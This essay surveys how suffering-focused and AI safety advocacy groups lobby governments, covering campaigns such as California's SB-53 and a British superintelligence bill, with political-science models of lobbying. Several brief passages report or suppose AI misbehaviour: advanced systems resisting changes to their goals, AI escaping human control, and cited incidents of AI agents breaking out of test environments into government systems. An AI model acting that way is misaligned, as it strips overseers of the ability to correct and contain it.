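# How advocacy groups can influence governments on suffering reduction and AI policy

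## Who lobbies for these causes and how governments decide

An advocacy group is an organisation that tries to change public policy without seeking office. Most speak for their own members, such as employers, nurses or gun owners. A smaller number speak largely for others: animals, patients in extreme pain, people who will live centuries from now, and AI systems that may one day be able to feel. Some of these groups want governments to prevent severe suffering. Others want them to reduce long-term risks, meaning risks whose worst effects would fall on many future generations. Human extinction is the standard example.

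### Groups that put suffering first

The Center for Reducing Suffering defines suffering-focused ethics as a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Someone who holds such a view will usually choose to spare one person a day of agony over making a day slightly better for many contented people. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes some of these views on which a much larger amount of good can still justify an increase in suffering, and others, such as negative utilitarianism, on which nothing can justify it once the suffering is bad enough.

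An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a civilisation that spreads wildlife through the universe without considering how the organisms would suffer. The closest historical parallel in the guide is factory farming. By 2020, meat production killed about 70 billion land animals a year.

Two research organisations work mainly on s-risks, and neither is a lobby in the ordinary sense. The Center for Reducing Suffering counts wild animals, invertebrates and possibly sentient machines among the beings that matter. Its strategic plan is to pass its research to the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements and hope that they act on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how conflict between powerful AI systems could end in catastrophe. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it has begun to draft policies for AI companies.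 Its connection to governments is less direct. Its *2025 Plans* named state-run AI Safety Institutes as one route for its technical ideas, alongside AI companies and the wider AI safety community.

Groups with more immediate goals more often make direct requests to governments. Animal advocates run grassroots and legislative campaigns. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) has mostly campaigned for access to medication for very painful conditions, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. An OPIS policy paper on cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known, recommends letting doctors prescribe restricted substances such as psilocybin and LSD. ClusterFree, a newer group with the same concern, was seeking money to hire a second staff member when it announced itself. The whole field is very small,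 and the largest charity devoted to pain relief that the Happier Lives Institute (2026) could find had a budget of about $3.5 million a year.

### AI safety groups

ControlAI, a non-profit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It briefs lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and helps journalists and online creators cover the subject.

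The Future of Life Institute has a wider programme, working on AI legislation in American states and in Congress, on the European Union's AI Act in Brussels, and on a treaty against autonomous weapons at the United Nations. It too wants a ban on superintelligence, but the institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would lift the ban once there is broad scientific consensus that development is safe and strong public support for going ahead.

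Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for less. Former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023. According to its page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, the group is bipartisan, helps policymakers build a framework of rules for AI, addresses present and future harms, and takes no money from for-profit corporations.

### Where the aims meet and where they part

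Advocates for reducing s-risks and AI safety lobbyists share a good deal of common ground. DiGiovanni's list of promising ways to reduce s-risks includes better security inside AI laboratories and better coordination between them, and an AI safety lobbyist could make either request. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes cooperation a principle on its *About us* page. Almost everyone agrees that astronomical suffering is worth avoiding, and escalating conflict could itself cause it.

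The first disagreement is over what counts as success. Much AI safety work aims at alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. An AI that obeys its owner is still dangerous if the owner is cruel, and an AI that escaped control might end human life without creating suffering on a vast scale.

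They also disagree about extinction. People who expect the future to be good on balance have a strong reason to put human survival first, particularly since the worst s-risks look much less likely than extinction. Some add that if humanity survives, later generations can reflect on morality and correct present mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that humans may survive but lose the power to correct anything, for instance if they settle star systems too far apart to coordinate. No legislature is voting on space settlement, so this dispute has had little effect on lobbying so far.

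Advocacy groups disagree, however, about legal rights for AI. The Future of Life Institute's declaration opposes legal personhood for AI systems. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) makes the institute's case that companies could use AI persons to absorb liability, and that AI persons could copy themselves by the million and swamp elections or public debate. Brakel also reports the opposing view of the Sentience Institute, which wants legal rights for all sentient beings. It argues that rights raised the welfare of human groups who had lacked them and would probably do the same for sentient machines. The two positions are closer than they look, because the declaration also says that nobody should design AI systems that would deserve personhood. If developers obeyed that rule, there would be fewer artificial minds to suffer, but it would remain hard to decide how to treat a sentient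 machine that somebody built anyway.

### How a proposal becomes a lasting law

Groups can lobby governments from the inside, by communicating directly with policymakers and their staff, or from the outside, by putting pressure on policymakers through voters, the press, protests or petitions. Most groups do some of both, and the mix changes as a proposal advances.

Officials have to notice a problem before they will spend time on it. Advocacy groups can get their attention by making news, or by briefing lawmakers and helping them raise the subject themselves. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, signed a Future of Life Institute letter against superintelligence. Hansard (2026), the official record of the British Parliament, records Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanking ControlAI for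 its support in preparing a speech on superintelligence.

**Drafting.** Insiders then do most of the work of turning the concern into legal text. Groups with lawyers can offer a finished draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is model legislation that would apply American states' existing product liability rules to frontier AI companies. In Britain, ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. MPs often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), so even a complete draft may only be a way to draw attention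 to the issue. Outside groups can influence a draft by showing who would support it. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a coalition of conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups that agreed on 34 principles for AI.

**Vote and signature.** *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how California's first AI safety law took two attempts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB-1047, in February 2024. It would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for some kinds of damage. The industry fought it hard, but Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and other campaigners helped to get it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then set up an expert panel, which suggested transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new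 bill, SB-53, on that advice. To help it advance, his team limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for third-party audits. The governor's office brokered the final terms in August 2025, and Newsom signed the bill in September.

Inside lobbying at this stage is mostly this kind of bargaining over amendments. Outside lobbying, such as calls, letters and public coalitions, may be better suited to blocking legislation, because a bill can fail at many points. In 2025, child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups together helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules.

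Statutes leave officials to settle many details of enforcement later, such as what counts as a violation and how an investigation runs. Few voters follow these decisions, which favours groups with patient specialists. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research* page lists a November 2026 submission on how the EU's AI Office should conduct enforcement proceedings. Groups can also publish scorecards of company behaviour, go to court or support whistleblowers.

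After a law passes, a later government can repeal or defund it, and a higher level of government can override it. In the United States, a national law or rule can override state laws, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would have done this to state AI laws for three years. By late November technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) shows that the industry is still pressing for a single national rulebook. Americans for Responsible Innovation works against preemption. Advocates in this position are defending the status quo, so the obstacles that made their law hard to pass now make it hard to overturn.

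### Beneficiaries who cannot vote

Elected politicians pay attention to people who can reward or punish them. Animals, future people and possible AI minds can do neither, and they cannot donate, testify at a hearing or tell a newspaper that a law has failed them. The Center for Reducing Suffering counts among its main obstacles that society routinely ignores those who lack political power or representation, even though most people oppose suffering in principle. A group that speaks for them has to find voters who care on their behalf, and those voters usually care more about other things.

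This handicap affects some causes more than others. Groups that warn of extinction from AI can appeal to living voters' self-interest, since those voters would die too, and ControlAI credits part of its support in Parliament to thousands of messages from the public. Animal groups can't appeal to self-interest in this way, but they can show people real animals in cages. Advocates for possible AI minds have the hardest task, because many voters oppose their cause. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered American voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

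Votes do not fully explain which causes receive funding. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that funding to reduce pain outside rich countries comes to less than $10 million, compared with about $16.5 billion in international health assistance for HIV/AIDS in 2023. HIV patients in poor countries cannot vote in donor countries either, so people without a vote can sometimes attract very large sums, whatever the reason for the difference.

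### What a campaign can take credit for

Claims of success in this field tend to run together four outcomes that are worth keeping apart.

- **Access** means that a policymaker listens. Carson had it in March 2026, when he gave evidence to a Senate committee (Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, compares AI with the early internet platforms).
- **Stated support** means that a policymaker publicly agrees. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister to back Sobel's bill, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported. The government still rejected it.
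- **Enacted law** means a binding rule, such as SB-53.
- **Real change** means that companies, farms or hospitals behave differently and the risk or the suffering falls as a result.

Each is harder to get than the one before, and groups report the early ones most, partly because they are easy to count.

An enacted law does not prove that a campaign worked, because the law might have passed anyway. A campaign's effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody observes this alternative, called the counterfactual. If a bill had a 30% chance of passing without a campaign and a 40% chance with one, the campaign added ten percentage points, whether or not the bill passes. A campaign can also make a law pass sooner, change its wording, or make matters worse. 80,000 Hours, which recommends advocacy as a career, calls the role of advocates in SB-53 crucial,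 but acknowledges that several groups may work on the same issue and all claim partial credit.

A British case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a campaign influenced a government. ControlAI worked with Sobel on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). In October 2026 the government put forward its own clause for the same bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. ControlAI could fairly see that as progress. But the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had already warned of AI systems that might evade human control. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026)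 also points to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Ministers alarmed by those events might have acted without a campaign, and the sequence of dates is consistent with either explanation.

Some kinds of evidence cope with this problem better than others. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | How it estimates the counterfactual | Main weakness |
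|---|---|---|
| Field experiments | Researchers contact some lawmakers at random and compare them with the rest | Usually stops at access, stated support or a single vote |
| Lobbying records with a comparison group | Researchers compare similar bills, places or periods with and without lobbying | Groups choose their battles, often ones they expect to win |
| Case histories | Historians trace who proposed what, and when, and test rival explanations | Famous successes get more study than failures |
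| Surveys and interviews | Officials report what moved them | Memory is poor, and officials may be polite or self-serving |
| A group's own account | Often makes no estimate | The group needs to impress its donors |

The ranking excludes argument and theory, which can explain why a tactic should work but cannot measure whether it did. It also applies only to how well evidence shows that a tactic caused an outcome. A randomised trial can show that a briefing changed what a legislator said, but researchers cannot randomly assign national laws, and a change in stated support may never lead to a change in law. For enacted laws and changes in practice, the best available evidence is often a careful case history, which leaves doubt about who deserves credit.

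## What should suffering-focused groups ask governments for?

A campaign can succeed in passing a law that turns out to increase suffering. This risk is greater for groups that care about the distant future than for most others, because nobody can yet check the effects that matter most to them. Writers on suffering-focused ethics have responded in several ways. Some would spread concern for suffering before seeking specific laws. Others would try to reduce political polarisation and other conditions that make many disasters more likely. Some would settle their values first and then look for policies that serve them. Others think the best work on s-risks is technical research on AI systems, which gives lobbying a smaller role. These positions overlap, and several people defend more than one.

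### Promoting a value instead of a law

Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, argues against specific requests in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A group might campaign against climate change, for example, then learn that warming would on balance have reduced the suffering of wild animals, which would make its work counterproductive. Tomasik does not claim that warming has this effect, only that a group cannot rule out such surprises. He argues that people who share a value can change their projects when a surprise occurs.

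Even when a law is more likely to help than to hurt, the risk of harm can remove most of the value of campaigning for it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a campaign raises a law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, and that the law would prevent 100 units of suffering. The expected gain, meaning the average result over many such campaigns, is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. If there is a 40% chance that the law does equal harm instead, the expected gain falls by four-fifths, to 0.02 × 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 units, even though the campaign raises the law's chance of passing by just as much. At 50% the expected gain is zero, and above 50% a more effective campaign does more harm on average. If the possible harm is twice the size of the benefit, a 40% chance of harm is enough to produce an expected loss of 0.4 units.

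A smaller but safer law can therefore be the better request. Asking for a law worth 30 units, with a 5% chance of doing equal harm instead, has an expected value of 0.02 × 30 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.54 units. This literature calls an action robust, roughly, if it looks good across most of the ways the future might go, even if it is not the best in any one of them.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the campaign and the damage that a public defeat can do to a group's standing. It also assumes that no opponents mobilise in response and that the law is permanent. A legislature that notices the harm can repeal the law, which is one reason to ask for pilot schemes and review dates. The 40% is itself an estimate, and for effects centuries away it may be little better than a guess.

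The same calculation gives a rough test of Tomasik's alternative. Suppose a group instead spends the campaign money on winning over supporters who wait until they know what the law would do, then campaign for or against it with the same 2-point effect. They gain 2 units in either case. But if only a fifth of that influence lasts until then, the gain is again 0.4 units, no better than campaigning now. So the case for promoting values depends heavily on how long they last. Baumann (2021) treats this as unsettled in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, an overview for the Center for Reducing Suffering, writing that whether moral advocacy is the best approach depends partly on whether society will lock in its values or let them keep drifting.

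Tomasik also argues that many people already work on most policies, while very few promote a special concern for suffering, so each new advocate of that concern probably adds more than another person working on those policies. He adds that future generations will know things nobody now suspects, so leaving them with the right priorities may be the best way to prepare.

Promoting a value can also backfire. DiGiovanni warns that if people come to care about more kinds of beings, future civilisations might create more of them, some with miserable lives. Tomasik shares this worry, so he wants advocates to focus on suffering and not just on wider compassion. He observes that people who care about wild animals in a general way usually conclude that habitats need protecting, and give little thought to how the animals in them suffer. But someone might take a focus on suffering as a licence for violence,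 which would be terrible in itself and would discredit the cause. To guard against this, Tomasik would combine the priority on suffering with firm limits, such as never doing what most of humanity would regard as extremely evil. Magnus Vinding, a colleague of Baumann's, argues in *Reasoned Politics* (2022) that values have more room to get worse than to get better, so an advocate who pushes a few people towards cruelty or resentment may undo the good done by improving many others.

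Value promotion may still be worthwhile, but the uncertainty in the example applies to it too. Tomasik's argument better supports the claim that value promotion is flexible than the claim that it is safe.

It also gives a lobbyist little to do. Tomasik suggests editorials, journal articles, lectures and videos, none of which involves asking a government for anything. His nearest idea to a request is that people assessing a policy should give special consideration to the worst-off individuals, which a group could propose to a finance ministry or a parliamentary committee.

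One objection to promoting moral change is that it takes generations and its promoters may never learn whether they had any effect. In a post about his reasons for writing the book, Vinding replies that long-term efforts may be easier because fewer people compete in them. He compares political reasoning to literacy, which almost nobody had a few hundred years ago and which must have seemed an absurd goal for a whole population. His reply addresses the slowness of moral change better than the difficulty of measuring it. Literacy is easy to test. Surveys can ask about concern for suffering, but as Vinding points out, people's stated views on animals are already far ahead of how society treats them.

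### Reducing the conditions behind many disasters

Baumann's list of priorities includes values, but several of the other items come closer to something a legislature could vote on:

- **Polarisation.** Suggested remedies include voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting.
- **Malevolent leaders.** The aim is to limit the influence of people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits.
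- **The rule of law.** Legal researchers could work out how laws against threats and extortion might cover states, multinational companies and new kinds of actor. A United Nations convention could outlaw the use of AI to make threats.
- **Space.** A coherent set of international rules could replace the present free-for-all before anyone attempts large-scale settlement.

The idea of a risk factor, borrowed from medicine, connects these items. A doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Ajantaival (2025) argues in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* that a society can similarly guard against the worst outcomes without knowing exactly what they would look like. Risk factors probably also make each other worse. For example, a sadistic ruler is more dangerous in a bitterly divided country with advanced weapons. Ajantaival therefore recommends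 keeping many factors at fairly safe levels rather than trying to eliminate any single one.

The approach is also politically attractive because people can support it without sharing a suffering-focused view. Ajantaival borrows the image of a lottery in which some outcomes are s-risks. Preventing extinction is like buying humanity more tickets, which people disagree about, while reducing s-risks improves the tickets humanity already has, which almost everyone can welcome.

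Baumann excludes measures that are too hard to influence or likely to provoke a serious backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. Severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself be a source of s-risks, and lasting public dislike of the cause would hamper later campaigns. The superintelligence bans that ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want are a borderline case by this standard, because they are far narrower than a halt to technological progress but threaten the plans of rich companies.

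One objection to these measures is that nobody has any clue which actions make the long-term future better or worse. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding doubts this view and argues that even someone who accepts it can find reasons in virtue ethics to reduce suffering. Ajantaival relies on another of Vinding's replies, that people are often unsure of outcomes but fairly sure of strategies, as in games, business and politics. For example, a chess player who cannot foresee the final position still knows not to give away the queen. The comparison gives limited support, because chess players have learned from millions of finished games, while nobody has watched a civilisation approach an s-risk and avoid it.

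The list has two practical weaknesses. The first is that its broadest items are the least neglected. DiGiovanni notes that many people already work to reduce polarisation because they want better government. Tomasik's point about replaceability applies here, and a research group with a handful of staff will add little to a national debate on voting reform.

The other is the number of steps between the measure and any reduction in suffering. Voting reform has to reduce polarisation, less polarisation has to produce more compromise, and the compromises have to favour beings who have no vote. DiGiovanni describes a hopeful case in which a minority of legislators who care about such beings can trade for what they want. But polarisation could also fall because every party agreed to ignore animals. Compulsory voting and new electoral systems also help some parties and hurt others, so a group that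 campaigned for them could attract the partisan hostility it meant to reduce.

Ajantaival responds to the long chain by suggesting that groups choose intermediate goals they can measure, while remembering that these are not the real aim. He admits there is no clear consensus yet on which goals to choose. For a small organisation, the legal items on Baumann's list look more promising than the electoral ones, because few people are working on how extortion law might apply to AI systems or settlers in space, and no party has much to lose from the research.

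### From stated values to policies

Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* offers a two-step procedure for choosing requests. The first step is to state the values a policy should serve, defend them with arguments and stay open to changing them. The second is to treat which policy best serves those values as an open factual question. Someone who wants to reduce severe suffering may favour a particular ban at first, but has to drop it if the evidence shows that another measure prevents more suffering. Vinding thinks most political debate mixes up the two steps, so opponents can argue for years without finding out whether they disagree about values or facts.

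Vinding separates what a whole society should do from what a small, committed group with limited means should do. A society strongly motivated to reduce suffering would outlaw industrial practices that inflict intense suffering on animals for trivial purposes and forbid the creation of new kinds of beings that suffer. A small group today should look for changes that many people would accept with little personal sacrifice, such as better enforcement of existing cruelty laws.

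Vinding thinks a ban on creating new kinds of suffering beings may be the most feasible of his major proposals, since there is no large existing practice to end. Yet he considers advocating outright for it probably unwise for now, because a clumsy campaign could make the issue look alarmist. He would start with scientists and ethicists, whom legislators are more likely to take seriously.

Vinding's second step is hard to carry out because few countries have tried the policies in question and suffering is difficult to measure directly, so he instead judges policies by whether they increase cooperation, improve values, and leave people better able to reduce suffering later. He concedes that he must rely heavily on theory where evidence is scarce. Evidence is usually scarce on long-term questions, and his conclusions there are close to Baumann's.

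Political realists raise a deeper objection. According to the philosopher Simon Hope of the University of Stirling, they hold that political philosophy should take its direction from the practice of politics, not from ordinary moral reasoning, and they allow moral considerations only where that practice supports them or is compatible with them. On this view, a group that settles its ethics first has started in the wrong place. Vinding has a partial reply, because he considers political practice when he weighs the evidence. A policy that looks beneficial may be harmful overall if people react badly enough to it or its supporters. This addresses the worry about naivety, but a realist would still ask what gives the values their authority.

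Vinding says politicians may dislike his procedure because clear values give opponents something to attack, make it awkward to support a party line that the evidence contradicts, and expose hypocrisy. For example, a minister who declares that everyone's suffering counts equally will have trouble defending a budget spent almost entirely at home. Coalitions also often hold together because their members want the same clause for different reasons. Advocates can therefore use the two steps to choose their own requests, but they should not make a minister's agreement on values a condition of working together.

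Vinding argues that uncertainty is compatible with determination, in response to the worry that a group honest about its doubts will persuade nobody. On this view, someone who is 70% confident that policy A is significantly better than policy B can campaign hard for A. In the earlier example, if the other 30% stood for equal harm, the campaign would still have an expected gain of 0.8 units. That is a reason to go ahead, but the gain is 60% less than if the benefit were certain, so a group with several possible campaigns should compare their expected gains before committing itself.

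### Technical work on AI systems

DiGiovanni makes an argument that could make most lobbying secondary. Advanced AI systems may pursue their goals consistently and try to stop anyone from changing those goals. If one gained enough power, its goals could shape the world for a very long time. Researchers who influence such systems before that happens would only need to foresee which designs are more likely to lead to a bad and lasting state, rather than predict centuries of politics.

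Much of this research concerns conflict. Two AI systems that fail to reach a bargain might carry out threats that serve neither one's goals, much as states end up in wars that leave both worse off. One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that designers give a system in the hope that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead of the things that really matter. Work of this kind changes only a few features of the future, so it has fewer ways to go wrong than trying to reform a whole political system.

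The benefits of technical work are also uncertain. DiGiovanni doubts that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks. It could give a cruel owner an obedient AI, or it could lead to a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in teaching a system to care about suffering but a small error reverses its aim. OpenAI had a harmless case of this in 2019, when a bug made a language model maximise outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them. Targeted research may also be useless if its specific assumptions about how events will unfold are wrong.

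Governments still have a role in this plan because safeguards work only if developers install them. Companies racing each other have little incentive to adopt measures that help only in rare disasters and don't improve ordinary performance. DiGiovanni suggests better security and coordination, as well as checks and balances inside the companies, all of which lawmakers could require or encourage. Lawmakers cannot sensibly require surrogate goals while researchers are still working out how to build them, so groups could more realistically ask for research funding.

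Much of the disagreement with Tomasik and Baumann is about timing. If AI systems may soon lock in the values that govern the future, a fifty-year programme of moral persuasion will finish too late. If that is unlikely, or impossible to prevent, better institutions and wider moral concern have time to work, a point DiGiovanni makes about institutions. A group unsure which is true has some reason to divide its effort between the two approaches, provided it is large enough to do both well.

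### Working with people who want something else

Advocates with opposite aims can cancel out each other's efforts. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying against space exploration to prevent future suffering, while another lobbies for it in the hope of a great civilisation. Both might do better by agreeing on how to explore space with less risk of suffering. Promoting suffering-focused ethics can start a similar contest if others respond by promoting their own values harder. Tomasik accepts this criticism and thinks advocates should do some work that people of many moral outlooks can welcome, but he sees nothing wrong with promoting one's own values as well, since most other activists do.

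However, joining a coalition can mean accepting a weaker law. Suppose a group alone could raise a law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, and a coalition could raise it by 6, but only if the group accepts a version worth 40 units instead of 100. The coalition still offers the larger expected gain, 2.4 units against 2. But partners tend to give up first the clauses that no voter will miss, and for a suffering-focused group those may be the clauses about wild animals or possible AI minds. If the group wanted the law only for those clauses, the weaker version might be worth close to nothing to it, however easily it passed. So a group should decide before it joins which clauses it cannot do without.

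The remaining objection is that any specific request may lock in a mistake. This risk is greatest for measures that are hard to reverse, such as treaties, and much smaller for a pilot scheme or a grant. It is also smaller when a group opposes something plainly harmful. Vinding argues that people can be very confident that exceptionally harmful proposals are harmful, even while unsure which of several sensible policies is best. When a group opposes such a proposal, the 40% chance of error in the example might fall to a few per cent.

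But a group that only blocked new harms would do nothing for the animals now in factory farms or the patients now in pain. Helping them requires positive measures and some tolerance for error. Vinding defends acting without knowing the ideal policy on the grounds that the bar for doing significantly better than the status quo is fairly low. This argument is most convincing where the suffering is already visible, because officials can check within a few years whether a measure reduced it, and much less convincing for requests whose benefits would appear only in the distant future.

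## Theories of how lobbying changes policy

Once a group has chosen what to ask for, it has to decide which lawmakers to approach and what to offer them. Political scientists have several models of lobbying, which lead to conflicting advice on these choices. Most describe the US Congress, where members vote more independently than in parliaments with strong party discipline, so the models need some adjustment for the UK or the EU.

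In a 1963 study of American trade policy, Bauer, Pool and Dexter reported that lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them, an odd pattern that any model of lobbying has to explain. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) found growing agreement among later researchers that groups approach both allies and wavering legislators, but not firm opponents. The evidence is indirect because American disclosure rules do not require lobbyists to name the legislators they contact. Researchers instead use surveys or infer the targets from spending.

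### Money for votes or access

In the simplest model, lobbying is a trade in which a group gives campaign money and a legislator gives a vote in return. No court would enforce such a deal, so either side could take what the other gives and then not do its part. Theorists have suggested that both sides keep the deal because they expect to deal with each other again, or that groups pay part of the money before the vote and the rest after.

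The sums involved look too small to buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) discusses a careful study of American farm bills, which estimated that farm groups won votes by giving only $180 more during the 1985 debate and $130 more in 1990. If votes were for sale at those prices, almost anyone could afford one. The typical donation from a political action committee, the fund through which an American group gives to candidates, was well under $1,000, and most of the money went to legislators who already agreed with the donor. Think tanks that had no money to give were also able to get meetings.

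A weaker version of the theory is that money buys access, such as a returned phone call. Newer research is more supportive of the exchange model in general. *How Lobbying Matters* (Garlick, Junk and Brown, 2025) reviewed a decade of better data and concluded that lobbyists do exchange money for political access and influence. A small charity cannot outspend an industry, but lobbying records suggest that existing policy already reflects past spending, so new money may change less than people expect.

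*Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) models what determines the price of a legislator's support. Legislators want money and votes to be re-elected, so a group has to make up for any votes they would lose by backing its policy. In a made-up example, backing a ban on hen cages would lose one legislator 500 votes and another, from a farming district, 5,000. If $20 of campaign spending wins back one vote, the first legislator's support costs $10,000 and the second's $100,000. The price also depends on how much a legislator can get done, which varies with ability, priorities and committee seats.

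Groups should therefore do best where voters are indifferent, uninformed or evenly divided, because a legislator who helps them there loses little support from voters. Voters who care about a policy get some protection even if nobody has organised them. On this model, a group with almost no money should look for legislators whose voters would not object to its request, and for technical questions on which few voters have a view.

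### Persuasion and reputation

In other models, lobbyists influence policy by giving lawmakers information. Lawmakers are often unsure what a bill would do or what their constituents would think of it, and a lobbyist may know. But the lobbyist has a reason to slant that information, so a sensible lawmaker discounts what the lobbyist says.

An example shows how large the discount can be. A lawmaker thinks a bill has a 40% chance of being good. A neutral expert endorses 80% of good bills and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 such bills, 40 are good and 60 are bad, so the expert endorses 32 good bills (80% of 40) and 12 bad ones (20% of 60). An endorsement therefore raises the lawmaker's belief that the bill is good from 40% to 73% (32 ÷ 44).

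An advocate endorses all 40 good bills and 90% of the 60 bad ones, or 54. The endorsement raises the belief that a bill is good only from 40% to 40 ÷ (40 + 54), or 43%. The advocate may know the subject better than the expert does, but the endorsement carries little information because nearly every bill receives it.

An advocate's refusal to endorse a bill gives the lawmaker much more information than an endorsement does. The advocate refuses to endorse only 6 of the 100 bills, and all 6 are bad, so a refusal convinces the lawmaker that the bill is bad. The neutral expert refuses to endorse 56 bills, 8 of which are good, so after the expert's refusal the lawmaker sees a 14% chance that the bill is good. An AI safety group can therefore influence a lawmaker more by refusing to endorse a weak AI safety bill than by supporting a strong one.

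The same numbers also give the value of a reputation. Suppose the lawmaker votes for a bill only if it is more likely good than bad. An endorsement then changes the vote only if the advocate endorses fewer than 40 of the 60 bad bills. An advocate known to endorse only good bills would win 40 votes out of 100. Lying about one bad bill would win one extra vote, but if the lawmaker found out and stopped listening, the advocate would lose an average of 0.4 votes on every later bill. The lie gains votes overall only if fewer than 2.5 bills remain, or fewer than 5 if the lawmaker has a 50% chance of finding out. A group that expects to be around for years therefore has more reason to be honest than a coalition formed for one vote. Hall and Deardorff add that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress and that even milder deception loses them access.

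This mechanism works only if lawmakers eventually learn which bills were good. Nobody will catch a group exaggerating a benefit expected in two centuries, so groups concerned with long-term risks have to earn trust through claims that people can check sooner. Researchers can also test how much the source of a message matters, as one field experiment did by comparing a lobbyist with a legislative staffer.

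Lawmakers depend less on anyone's reputation when they can inspect the evidence themselves. *Changing Minds*, a textbook chapter on information in politics, gives the example of American airline deregulation in the 1970s. Economists argued that competition would lower fares without ruining the industry, but their case was abstract and every airline except United fought it. Federal price rules covered only flights between states, and two airlines that flew only within California and only within Texas, respectively, were already cheap, popular and profitable. Reformers could point to them as proof. The chapter adds that stagflation and Senator Edward Kennedy's need for centrist ideas also played a part. A small group can look for a comparable case, such as a region that has already tried the policy.

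The main problem with persuasion models is that they predict the wrong targets. They imply that groups won't lobby their allies, who are already convinced, but groups do. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) proposed in *Counteractive Lobbying* that groups lobby their allies because the other side has lobbied them too. In the example, suppose an opponent who attacks every bad bill and 30% of good ones attacks a bill that the neutral expert has endorsed. Of the expert's 44 endorsed bills, the opponent would attack all 12 bad ones and about 9.6 of the 32 good ones, so the lawmaker's belief that the bill is good falls from 73% to 44%, and the vote is lost unless somebody answers the attack.

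A group that accepts this model should find out which friendly lawmakers its opponents are meeting, then meet those lawmakers again to answer the opponents' arguments. Austen-Smith and Wright found support for their theory in lobbying over Supreme Court nominations. Hall and Deardorff object that the theory explains only visits to weak allies, who might change sides, while in practice lobbyists concentrate on their strongest allies.

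### Free help for allies

Hall and Deardorff argue that most lobbying helps lawmakers who already agree with the lobbyist, rather than trying to change anybody's mind. Lawmakers care about many subjects and have time for few of them. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can give a sympathetic lawmaker research, draft amendments, speeches and news of how colleagues plan to vote. This help, which Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, lets lawmakers do more of what they already wanted to do.

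The theory explains why advocacy groups give the most attention to their strongest allies. Suppose a lawmaker's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on animal welfare. An animal group writes a speech that would have taken the office 8 hours. If the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, it spends only 0.8 of those hours on animal welfare. An office that devotes half its week to the subject would spend 4, so the same speech would free up five times as much time for animal welfare there.

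Lobbyists can limit this leakage by offering help that the lawmaker can use only by contributing effort too. Only a member can introduce an amendment or call in favours from colleagues, so a group's draft amendment is useless until the office puts its own staff to work on it. The office then spends more time on the group's subject and postpones something lower on the lawmaker's list. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works this way.

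The theory also implies that groups should seek powerful allies, such as committee chairs and party leaders, because an hour of their effort moves a bill further. ControlAI's work with Alex Sobel on a bill to ban superintelligence only partly fits the theory, because Sobel was willing but had little power to get the ban passed through a private member's bill.

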